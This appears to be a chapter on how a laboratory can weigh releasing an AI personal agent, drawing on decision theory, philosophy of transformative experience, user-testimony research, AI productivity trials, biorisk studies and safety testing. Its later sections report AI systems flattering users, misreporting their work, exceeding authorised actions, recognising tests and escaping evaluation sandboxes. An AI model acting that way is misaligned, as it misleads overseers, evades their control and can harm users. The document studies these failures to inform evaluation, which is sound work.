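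One simple way to account for outcomes nobody has thought of is to add a single catch-all row for them to the table. Suppose the laboratory gives this row a probability of 0.1 and a value of −30. It then multiplies each of the other probabilities by 0.9 so that the total is still 1.

| How ten years with the agent turn out | Value | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users gain an adviser who helps them live better | 10 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
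| Users gain a modest convenience | 2 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Users lose the ability to run their own lives | −20 | 0.18 | −3.6 |
| Something nobody has thought of | −30 | 0.1 | −3 |
| Expected value of releasing | | | −1.56 |

The new row reverses the answer, so the laboratory should now keep the agent to itself. The three original rows still add up to 1.44, but the new row makes the total negative. Yet the −30 and the 0.1 have the least evidence of any numbers in the table. If the catch-all were worth −10, the total would be 0.44, and if the surprise were pleasant and worth 30, the total would be 4.44.

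The result also depends on how the laboratory scales the other rows. Multiplying them all by 0.9 assumes that the unimagined outcome takes probability from each in proportion. But perhaps the laboratory set the third row at 0.2 because it had a vague sense that something might go badly wrong, and part of that risk is what it now puts in the catch-all. If the whole 0.1 came out of the third row, the total would be 5 + 0.6 − 2 − 3 = 0.6, and releasing would again be the better choice. The laboratory would have to check whether its original estimate already included the unimagined outcome, to avoid counting it twice.

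Not releasing may also bring surprises. The table fixes that option at 0, as if life without the agent were fully understood. A rival might publish a worse agent in the meantime, or the laboratory might miss a benefit it would have discovered only by releasing. A planner who adds a catch-all to only one option builds in a preference for the other.

Managers can still use the calculation to see how much depends on the guess. The total reaches zero if the catch-all has a value of −30 and a probability of about 0.05, or a value of −14.4 and a probability of 0.1. Managers who favour release must therefore believe either that the chance of an unimagined outcome as bad as −30 is below about one in twenty, or that such outcomes would be milder than −30. Debating those beliefs is more useful than debating the total of −1.56 alone. A later section covers how to choose when nobody can narrow the range.

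### Borrowed values

Paul has an objection to averaging that would apply even if all the numbers were sound. According to Pettigrew, Paul accepts that a chooser can expand the table and put probabilities in it, but she worries about where those probabilities come from. Someone choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream can imagine eating each because they remember both, but a prospective parent has to borrow the values of other parents. Paul thinks a person who makes a major choice this way is alienated from it and faces "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". In her view, the choice would be inauthentic because it would not come from the person's own point of view.

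For Paul, whether a choice is authentic depends on how a person arrives at a value as well as on whether the value is right. Villiger points out that, on Paul's view, a person who somehow knew the correct value without imagining the outcome would still not choose authentically. Paul makes exceptions for outcomes such as being attacked by sharks, which a person can authentically refuse without imagining them, and for cases where science predicts the value of an outcome very accurately, as with the long-term effects of heroin.

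Pettigrew replies that consulting other people is different from obeying them. Suppose a survey finds that 70% of parents place a high value on parenthood, and a reader takes 70% as the chance that they would too. If the reader then learned that their own values differed drastically from those of the surveyed parents in every other part of life, they would drop the estimate. Someone who was merely following the majority would have no reason to, since the majority would still think the same. The reader was using the survey to learn about their own values, which they were still trying to satisfy.

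Dougherty and colleagues make a similar point about a case of Paul's. Anne has always thought that having a child would make her miserable, but she decides to have one because she learns that it would best satisfy her preferences. Paul finds this bizarre, while Dougherty and colleagues think Anne is changing her mind in response to evidence. They argue that a choice can be first-personal either because the chooser imagines the outcome from the inside or because the chooser aims to satisfy their own desires. Authenticity plausibly requires the second, which is possible even when the chooser relies on testimony.

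I find nothing in Paul's reply that would settle the matter for someone who disagrees about authenticity, and Villiger notes that the literature has no satisfactory account of what authenticity requires.

The dispute matters less for a laboratory, because its managers are not choosing their own futures. Pettigrew observes that concerns about alienation and authenticity apply to choices people make for themselves in a way they don't to choices made for others. A doctor who picks a treatment from trial results, for example, has not betrayed her own point of view. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, likewise link the problem of predicting value to cases where the chooser's own experience is a relevant part of the outcome.

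Borrowing values is closer to a duty for an institution. If a manager imagined herself with the agent, felt sure she would love it and entered its value as 10, she would be choosing from her own point of view, which would be a poor reason to release it to strangers. She ought to use the best evidence about what those strangers would value.

Paul's worry still partly applies to the users. If each of them can decide whether to use the agent, the laboratory's average determines only what they are offered. But if employers and schools adopt the agent and expect everyone to use it, the choice has in effect been made for them, based on a number drawn from other people's lives. A laboratory can take this into account by asking how freely people will be able to refuse, separately from whether its estimate is accurate.

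### How much depends on what it is like

Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson (2017) question whether making a choice requires knowing the value of an experience one cannot yet imagine. According to Villiger, they use the term "texture fetishist" for a person who values an outcome almost entirely for what it feels like to live through it. Most people also care about other things, such as whether they are doing good or keeping their commitments, and can often judge these beforehand. Bykvist (2019) accepts that Paul's approach has some truth in a narrow set of cases, such as trying a new taste in a safe setting where nothing else important is at stake, but doubts that it applies to large life choices.

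Villiger agrees with Paul that the unknown value of an experience can always swamp the values a person can assess. But this threatens Paul's own solution, which is to choose based on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. Critics ask why the unknown value could not swamp the value of discovery too. Her solution also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, since both offer a discovery.

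Swamping is a danger only when the unknown part of a product's value could outweigh the known part. Suppose a laboratory can assess everything about a product except what it is like to live with, and values the known part at 4. If it has good reason to think the experience could add or subtract no more than 3, the total lies between 1 and 7, and the laboratory can release the product without knowing the value of the experience. If the experience could add or subtract 15, the total could be anywhere from -11 to 19, and the known part can't settle the decision. The faster coding model clearly belongs to the first case. A bound as tight as 3 would be hard to defend for an adviser that may change what its users want from life.

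### Building up from similar experiences

Other philosophers think people can imagine more than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Amy Kind's view that imagining a familiar experience and imagining a transformative one differ only in degree. A person who has babysat can start from that experience and work step by step towards imagining being a parent. How far they get depends on how good their imagination is, and art may help.

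In *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, Sharadin argues that what an experience is like for someone depends on what that person is like and on facts they can know without having the experience. Parenthood, for example, usually brings a shortage of sleep and money, and many people already know how they respond to both.

A laboratory could ask people who have kept a diary for decades, or had the same family doctor since childhood, what it is like to be able to look up an old quarrel or to be known for so long. It also knows that the agent will answer at three in the morning and will not forget, so it could ask what this would mean for a lonely user and for a busy one.

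The scaling is least reliable where the parts affect one another. Someone who likes their diary and their doctor may not like a diary that gives advice, because they may stop writing honestly in it. *Making transformative decisions*, a thesis from the University of St Andrews, finds Kind's proposal more promising than some alternatives but rejects it.

Mathony and Messerli (2022), in a meta-analytic study that Villiger cites, found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against the idea that transformative experiences pose a special problem for prediction, but people could be equally poor at predicting both. A lifelong AI adviser may also be less like anything in the data than parenthood is.

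The encyclopedia also describes the view of Nomy Arpaly, who blames much of the difficulty on our "crappy" imaginations. Often the details of an experience haven't occurred to us. Anyone could work out that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, but most people have never considered it. Some of what a laboratory puts in its catch-all will be like this, and the laboratory can find it by thinking harder.

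Suppose somebody at the laboratory realises that the user's sister will have an agent too. Each sister will then have a patient adviser that has recorded only her side of the quarrel six years ago. The laboratory can now describe this outcome and ask people with long family feuds how bad it would be. If it moves 0.04 of the catch-all's 0.1 probability to a new row worth −5, again for illustration, the expected value of releasing rises from −1.56 to −0.56. The next outcome somebody thinks of might be worse than the catch-all's −30, in which case the expected value would fall.

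## What the reports of people who have used a system can show

A laboratory will find some of the outcomes missing from its table by thinking harder. Someone who has lived with the personal agent has already experienced them, and their account of how life has gone reflects those outcomes even if they can't name them. Once a trial begins, the laboratory can therefore use testimony, which is what people say about an experience they have had.

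Elizabeth Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* that even a woman who could not know beforehand what parenthood would be like could decide rationally whether to become a parent by relying on what parents say about its value.

Harman concludes that it is generally reasonable to rely on what people say about the value of their lives, but accepts that parents can be unreliable witnesses because they are glad their children exist. A parent can reasonably be glad of this even if their own life is worse as a result, and may mistakenly report that gladness as a benefit to themselves.

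Users of the agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the agent advises a woman to move to Leeds, where she meets her husband. If an interviewer asks whether she is glad she had the agent, she will say yes, and she might say so even if ten years of its advice had made her lose most of her friends and her confidence in her own judgement. The interviewer would learn more by asking separately about her marriage, her friendships and her confidence in her judgement.

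### Other people's reports and one's own imagination

The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues compared testimony with imagination in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (*Science*, 2009). According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female students each had a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before her date, a woman saw either the man's photograph and profile or another woman's rating of her own date with him. She predicted how much she would enjoy the date and then saw the other information too, so that all the women went in knowing the same things. The abstract, quoted in Bownds (2009), *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, gives the number of participants as 25, presumably because the other eight women supplied the first rating of each man.

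Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009) reports that the gap between predicted and actual enjoyment of a date was 49% smaller for women who saw only a stranger's rating than for women who saw a profile. For example, if the profile group missed by 20 points on the 100-point scale, the rating group would have missed by about 10. Even so, 84% of the women thought a profile would help them more with a future date than a rating would.

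In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that a peer would supposedly use to assign them one of three personality types. Every student received the unflattering type C. Half had predicted their reaction after reading descriptions of the types, and half after learning only how one earlier student had felt about being a C. The second group's predictions had 63% less error. When the researchers described the experiment to 63 other students, most expected the descriptions to lead to more accurate predictions.

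A report can also reflect things that a description leaves out. *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes a 2006 experiment in which people received a prize and then did a tedious task. Newcomers who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted their own feelings accurately, while those who knew what the prize was predicted badly, apparently because they imagined winning it and forgot about the task. The laboratory might make the same mistake by picturing the agent's good advice and overlooking the daily effort of keeping its record correct.

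The laboratory's managers will know both what the agent does and what its users say, and people who have both kinds of information tend to give the reports too little weight. Walsh and Ayton asked 639 people to imagine receiving a diagnosis and to predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. One group read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. A second group learned only that ten people living with the unnamed condition had an average happiness of 6.5, and a third group received both. Predictions were lowest with the description alone, higher with both, and highest with the patients' average alone, though even that group predicted less than 6.5. In further studies, people still discounted the average when the number of patients behind it changed.

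Nobody in the study developed kidney disease, so 6.5 was only the best available estimate of how they would have felt. A patient's 6.5 may also not mean the same as a healthy student's 6.5, because, as Walsh and Ayton note, people can reinterpret a scale once they have experienced an event.

Refusing to believe a report can do harm, too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Arpaly's example of a depressed person whose family doesn't believe reports of the illness because they can't imagine it. A manager who loves the agent could likewise dismiss a user's complaint that it makes her feel watched, because the manager can't imagine feeling that way.

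People also have mistaken ideas about whom to ask. In *Predicting what we will like*, Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) found that a stranger's reaction sometimes predicts what someone will like as well as a friend's reaction does, and that a friend's advice is sometimes no better than knowing how another person felt. So asking users "How has the last month been?" may be more useful than asking "Would you recommend the agent to people like you?"

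In the passage Bownds quotes, Gilbert and his colleagues acknowledge that another person's report predicts better than imagination when people differ little and imagine badly, but worse when they differ a lot and imagine well. Gilbert thinks people differ very little. According to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), he predicts that two people picked at random who each ranked all human experiences would agree on 99% of the order. But parents' reports of parenthood conflict. A speed date also takes only five minutes and leaves the person who judges it much as she was, while a decade with an adviser might change her.

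### Who the reports come from

A person can learn her own chance of a given experience from conflicting reports only if she knows which reports apply to her. The philosopher Sarah Moss, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, gives the example of childbirth. Suppose 50% of people who have given birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of women who decline an epidural, an injection that numbs the lower body, do. The 50% doesn't apply to a pregnant woman who intends to decline one, because she belongs to a different reference class, the group from which a probability is carried over to a new case. A woman who is unsure whether she will have an epidural doesn't know that her chance is 50% either, because she can't rule out belonging to that class.

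Moss's condition is strict, since a person might always have some unnoticed trait that puts her in a different class. But Moss is concerned with knowledge, and a person can calculate an expected value from probabilities that don't amount to knowledge. Suppose that 20% of the women decline an epidural. The rate among those who have one must then be 60%, because 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%. A woman who thinks she is equally likely to have an epidural or decline one can use the average of the two rates, 35%, as her own probability.

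She can do this only because somebody has sorted the reports by whether the mother had an epidural. With a new kind of experience, people may not know which traits to sort by, or which of those traits they have. Ten years with the agent might suit people who already have someone to argue with and harm people who don't. If the laboratory never asked users whether they had such a person, it would publish one average that described neither group.

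Participants in a voluntary trial always differ from everyone else in that they volunteered. Suppose 80% of the volunteers in the agent's trial approve of the agent, but only 40% of the people who didn't volunteer would approve if they used it. All numbers in this example are illustrative. The approval rate after release then depends on who uses the agent.

| Share of eventual users who resemble the volunteers | Share of all users who approve |
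|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |

The difference can reverse the laboratory's decision. Suppose the agent is worth 5 to each user who approves and −5 to each user who doesn't. The volunteers' figures give an average of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, so the laboratory would release the agent. If only a tenth of users resemble the volunteers, the average is 0.44 × 5 − 0.56 × 5 = −0.6, and the laboratory would hold it back.

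In practice, the laboratory wouldn't know the 40%. Suppose it invites 1,000 likely users at random, 100 accept, and 80 of those approve. The other 900 might all have approved or all disapproved, so approval in the whole group could be anywhere between 8% and 98%. Recruiting more people who are eager to take part would make the 80% more precise but would give no information about the 900.

The laboratory could learn more by going back to the people who refused. Suppose it picks 100 of the 900 at random and offers them enough money that 70 agree to take part, of whom 28 approve. If those 100 are typical of the 900, overall approval must lie between about 33% and 60%. The range is still wide because the 30 who refused again might have approved or disapproved, and the payment might lead some participants to overstate their approval. But the laboratory would have good reason to doubt the 80% figure,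 which it would not have gained by recruiting another thousand enthusiasts.

### Whether users know what a system did for them

Harman's defence of testimony concerns what an experience is worth to the people who have it. Users also claim that a tool has effects, such as saving them time or making them calmer. To know whether it does, they would have to compare their experience with what would have happened without the tool, which they never observe.

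Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested a claim of this kind in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and reuse) for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided for nearly every task whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, though they could choose not to use AI.

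Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but after the study the programmers estimated that AI had shortened them by 20%.

The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result, and gave them details of the study design, the projects and the programmers' experience with AI. Economists expected tasks to take 39% less time, and machine-learning experts expected 38% less. Both groups' predictions were further from the measured effect than the programmers' estimates.

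The programmers were poor judges of the overall effect, but Becker and colleagues calculated the 19% from the times those programmers recorded for each task. The researchers reached a different answer from the programmers because they had randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI and could compare the two groups. A programmer who had just finished a task with AI could remember how long it took, but had no record of the same task done without AI.

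Random assignment also let the researchers avoid a problem in earlier field studies, which had counted lines of code or completed pull requests (proposed changes that other programmers review). AI can raise both counts without anybody getting more done, because it may write longer code or a programmer may split the same work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI, so padding the code could not make AI look better.

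This was a small trial in an unusual setting. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown could have been slight. The researchers examined 21 features of the setting that might have contributed to the slowdown and found evidence that five did. They warned that the result did not show that AI was unhelpful elsewhere or that later models would slow developers down in the same setting.

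METR began a follow-up study in August 2025. METR (2026) estimated that programmers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. Still, METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that recent models probably speed programmers up, and by more than the raw data suggests.

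Its reason was that the people and tasks missing from the study were the ones AI helps most. Many programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do some of their work without AI. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is changing its methods. Refusals would probably bias a trial of the personal agent the other way, because those who refused would tend to be the people who liked the idea least. A laboratory has to find out why people are missing before it can tell whether its result is too high or too low.

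Given the follow-up, the 19% slowdown is not a reliable estimate of the effect of current tools. But the programmers in the first trial still misjudged the effect on their own work by 39 percentage points. Some participants in the follow-up reported very large gains, but METR cautions that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

Records kept by software companies suggest that users may also miss a system's effects on other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a panel of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams assembled by Faros AI, which collects data on engineering work. By May 2026 individual developers were still showing gains, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains. A programmer may correctly report finishing sooner without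 knowing that a colleague spends the afternoon checking the result. Likewise, a user of the personal agent could accurately report feeling better supported while her sister gets fewer calls.

### A month of conversation with a chatbot

Time on a programming task is easier to measure than companionship. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial that is closer to the personal agent's case. The researchers randomly assigned 981 participants to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers measured participants' loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

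Speaking with the chatbot at first seemed better than using text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among the people who used it most. Across all kinds of conversation, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less social. Participants who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent on it, so a laboratory that asked only about trust would count those people as successes.

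The trial doesn't show whether heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot but not how much people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also can't show how people would have fared without a chatbot, because every group had one. The outcomes came from questionnaires, so they are a kind of testimony too. But people can more easily report how often they feel left out than judge whether a chatbot has made them less lonely. They can answer the first question from memory of the past week and leave the comparison to the researchers.

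Four weeks is also short for a product that people would keep for ten years. Results from one month will miss most of the dependence if it grows slowly, and will overstate the problem if heavy use is a novelty that wears off.

### Four questions to ask about user reports

User reports are much better evidence of how life with a system felt than of what the system caused. A laboratory can check the reports with four questions before it puts a number based on them into its table.

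1. Who is missing? The laboratory should count the people who refused, the people who left, and the parts of their lives that participants kept out of the trial. Suppose 1,000 people start using the agent and only 200 remain after five years, of whom 90% approve. Those 180 satisfied users are 18% of the people who started. Some of the other 800 may have liked the agent and left for reasons such as cost, so the laboratory needs to ask them.

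2. How long did they use the system? A report covers only the period its author has lived through. People also adapt, and Walsh and Ayton note that people who imagine a change in their lives tend to forget this. A user's delight in the first week may fade, and so may their irritation. Reports are also better when people give them at the time, because people remember past feelings inaccurately and recall untypical moments. Asking the agent's users a few questions every month would therefore tell the laboratory more than one long interview after five years. Very quick ratings have their own weakness, since they can reward flattery, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

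3. What did somebody measure independently? For each effect that users claim, the laboratory should look for a record or a comparison that doesn't depend on their overall impression. It could give the agent at once to half of the people who want it and to the others a year later, and compare how often each group sees friends or changes jobs. With the users' permission, it could also ask their families. Where no such measure exists, as with whether the agent's advice was wise, the laboratory should record the claim as the users' opinion.

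4. Did using the system change the standard they judge by? A user's rating of 9 may be partly a product of the change she is judging. The laboratory can ask users before they start what they would want from an adviser and what would make them stop using it, and then show them their answers a year later. Suppose a user wrote that she would stop if she found herself consulting the agent before her husband, and she now does so every day and is content. The laboratory should record both her old answer and her present contentment, because her rating of 9 would conceal the conflict between them.

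## What experts and laboratory tests can show before release

Until somebody has used a system, a laboratory has no user reports and must rely on its own tests and the judgement of experts. An expert may know how a system behaves, what effects it will have on people, or how good those effects are to live with, but knowing one of these does not guarantee knowing the others. A security engineer may be sure that the personal agent never reveals a user's secrets, but have no idea whether its users will confide less in their friends. A psychologist who can predict that they will may still not know what living that way is worth to them.

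| Question | Example | What a test before release can reach |
|---|---|---|
| How does the system behave? | Does the agent agree with a user who is plainly wrong? | A good deal, in the situations testers think to set up |
| What effects does it have? | Do users see their friends less? | Effects that appear within the length of a trial |
| How good are those effects to live with? | Is life with the agent and fewer friends a good one? | Very little, if nobody has lived that way |

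### An update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

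OpenAI trains such models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave the update to a small number of users to see how they liked it, and both sets of results looked good. Some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the launch process. It released the update on the basis of the good results despite the testers' vague concerns,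 and later called this "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a weaker check than it seemed. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had partly trained the update to earn, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the trial. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That mistake would matter more for the personal agent, because a user might like it for a month but regret it after five years.

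How much weight a tester's hunch deserves against good test results depends on how often testers have had the same feeling about updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI's accounts don't include such a record. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 7 of those 10 and about 27 of the 90 sound ones. Of the 34 updates that made them uneasy, 7 would have a serious fault, or about 21%. Of the other 66, 3 would, or about 5%. At those rates, a complaint would justify another two weeks of tests aimed at whatever the testers disliked, but would rarely justify abandoning the update. A laboratory can work out its own rates by recording every such complaint before launch and checking later how the update turned out.

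OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is qualitative and users' ratings look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy. Testers can still miss a fault because nobody has thought of the situation in which it matters. People had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, for example, which OpenAI had not seen as much a year before and had not made a primary focus.

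OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day because the model ran on its own service and not from published weights.

### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026, OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with little human help that it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

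Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved, in that it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within permitted limits. A model that pushes past obstacles may treat a permission requirement as another obstacle, so a laboratory that measured only how many tasks the model finished could mistake some of this unpermitted behavior for progress.

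Testers can find faults like these by comparing what they authorised, what the model did, and what it reported afterwards. They don't need to know what years with the model would be like. The laboratory in the running example could check in the same way whether its agent ever writes to a user's sister without permission.

The result of such a test still depends on the situation. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming agent, and found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as its Sol model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. Both findings could be right,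 because everyday programming and a cybersecurity exercise give a model different opportunities to misbehave. A laboratory therefore needs to test the situations its users will face, which for the personal agent include an argument at home and a bereavement.

Testing can also affect the outside world before release. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, another agent, which OpenAI was training without internet access, found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said this agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

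OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the main findings of OpenAI's report on its safety tests, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI released it with this weakness, although a related failure to report honestly had helped to stop GPT-6.1.

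GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi infers that OpenAI's future models will always recognise tests unless the company changes course. That claim goes well beyond the card. But even occasional recognition makes a good result less informative, because a model might behave well in tests and badly with users. Bad results are harder to dismiss, so OpenAI's evidence against GPT-6.1 was stronger than a similar amount of evidence for GPT-6.2 would be.

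### Measuring an effect at the laboratory bench

A model's answers to written questions about virology are part of its behaviour, but whether they help an untrained person do the work at a bench is a question about effects. Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Many people fear that AI could help novices make biological weapons, and a controlled trial lets researchers measure part of that effect without waiting for an attack. This is called lab learning, which means learning about a technology's effects without putting it to real use.

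Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. They attempted tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Each group had about 76 people. Four people (5.2%) completed the workflow in the AI group, and five (6.6%) did in the internet group. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates, calculated from these counts, runs from 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher.

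Too few people finished for the trial to show much about completion, but the results for individual tasks were more informative. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial does not show how later models would affect a novice's chances.

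A laboratory planning a trial of the personal agent could apply this lesson by choosing outcomes that are common enough to compare. A year-long trial with 150 people might include three divorces, from which the laboratory would learn almost nothing about the agent's effect on marriages. Evenings spent with a partner would be a better measure.

The biology trial's results were easier to interpret than those from a trial of the agent would be. Nobody doubted that an epidemic would be terrible, so the researchers only had to estimate how much AI changed the chance of one. A trial of the agent might show precisely that users spend 20% less time with friends and 30% less time worrying, and still leave researchers unsure whether the users' lives had improved.

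### How well experts have forecast AI

A laboratory can ask experts to forecast an effect when there is no time for a trial, or when the effect is too rare or slow for one. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute compared their forecasts with what had happened.

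The superforecasters saw a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the subject experts saw an 8.6% chance. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across four questions about AI's progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. Four questions are a small sample, and they are not independent, since anyone who underestimated AI in general would tend to miss all of them.

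The institute found a similar error in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when an AI model would match a team of leading virologists on a written test on solving laboratory problems. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already matched one in April 2025. The specialists also estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the test.

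Those last two numbers are forecasts of an effect, and checking them would take decades of observation. The first forecast was about behaviour, and a single test showed that it was wrong. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that written test scores overstate how much help a novice would get at the bench, which is a reason for caution about the fivefold rise.

A laboratory can't correct for these errors by assuming that experts always expect too little. In METR's first trial with programmers, outside experts expected AI to save far more time than it did. People can underestimate a system's capabilities while overestimating how much it will help its users. An adviser's good record of predicting one is weak evidence that they can predict the other, and neither record shows that they can judge how good a new way of life would be.

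The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to harm. The report also notes that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Inconclusive tests are a sensible reason to add a safeguard when the possible harm is enormous and the safeguard has fairly few drawbacks. They would be a weaker reason for a safeguard that made the model useless to biologists.

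### Learning when a mistake is permanent

A learner can find out only so much from forecasts and tests before it has to try something. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, have proved results about learners that can make permanent mistakes.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider a learner whose performance is guaranteed, in any computable environment, to eventually approach the best possible from its current position. Suppose such a learner stopped trying a certain button. In some possible environment consistent with everything it had seen so far, that button would bring a large reward. The learner would never find the reward, which would break the guarantee. It therefore has to keep trying everything, and will eventually try a fatal action if one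 is available.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, assuming an environment where, roughly, it never reaches a position that guarantees it nearly the highest possible reward from then on. Low rates of exploration don't help. For example, if a learner has a 1% chance of pressing a fatal button each day, its chance of surviving 1,000 days is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

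The theorem applies to learners that insist on finding the best course in every environment they might be in, so it does not show that all experimentation ends in disaster. A laboratory can settle for less and accept that it may never discover some valuable products. But the theorem does count against a common argument for release, that a laboratory must try everything to be sure of not missing a great benefit, because a laboratory that did this for long enough would also try whatever was fatal.

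A learner can do better if it has someone to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study this in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round the learner faces a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all the rounds is the product of its chances in each one, so even a 99.9% chance per round gives only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

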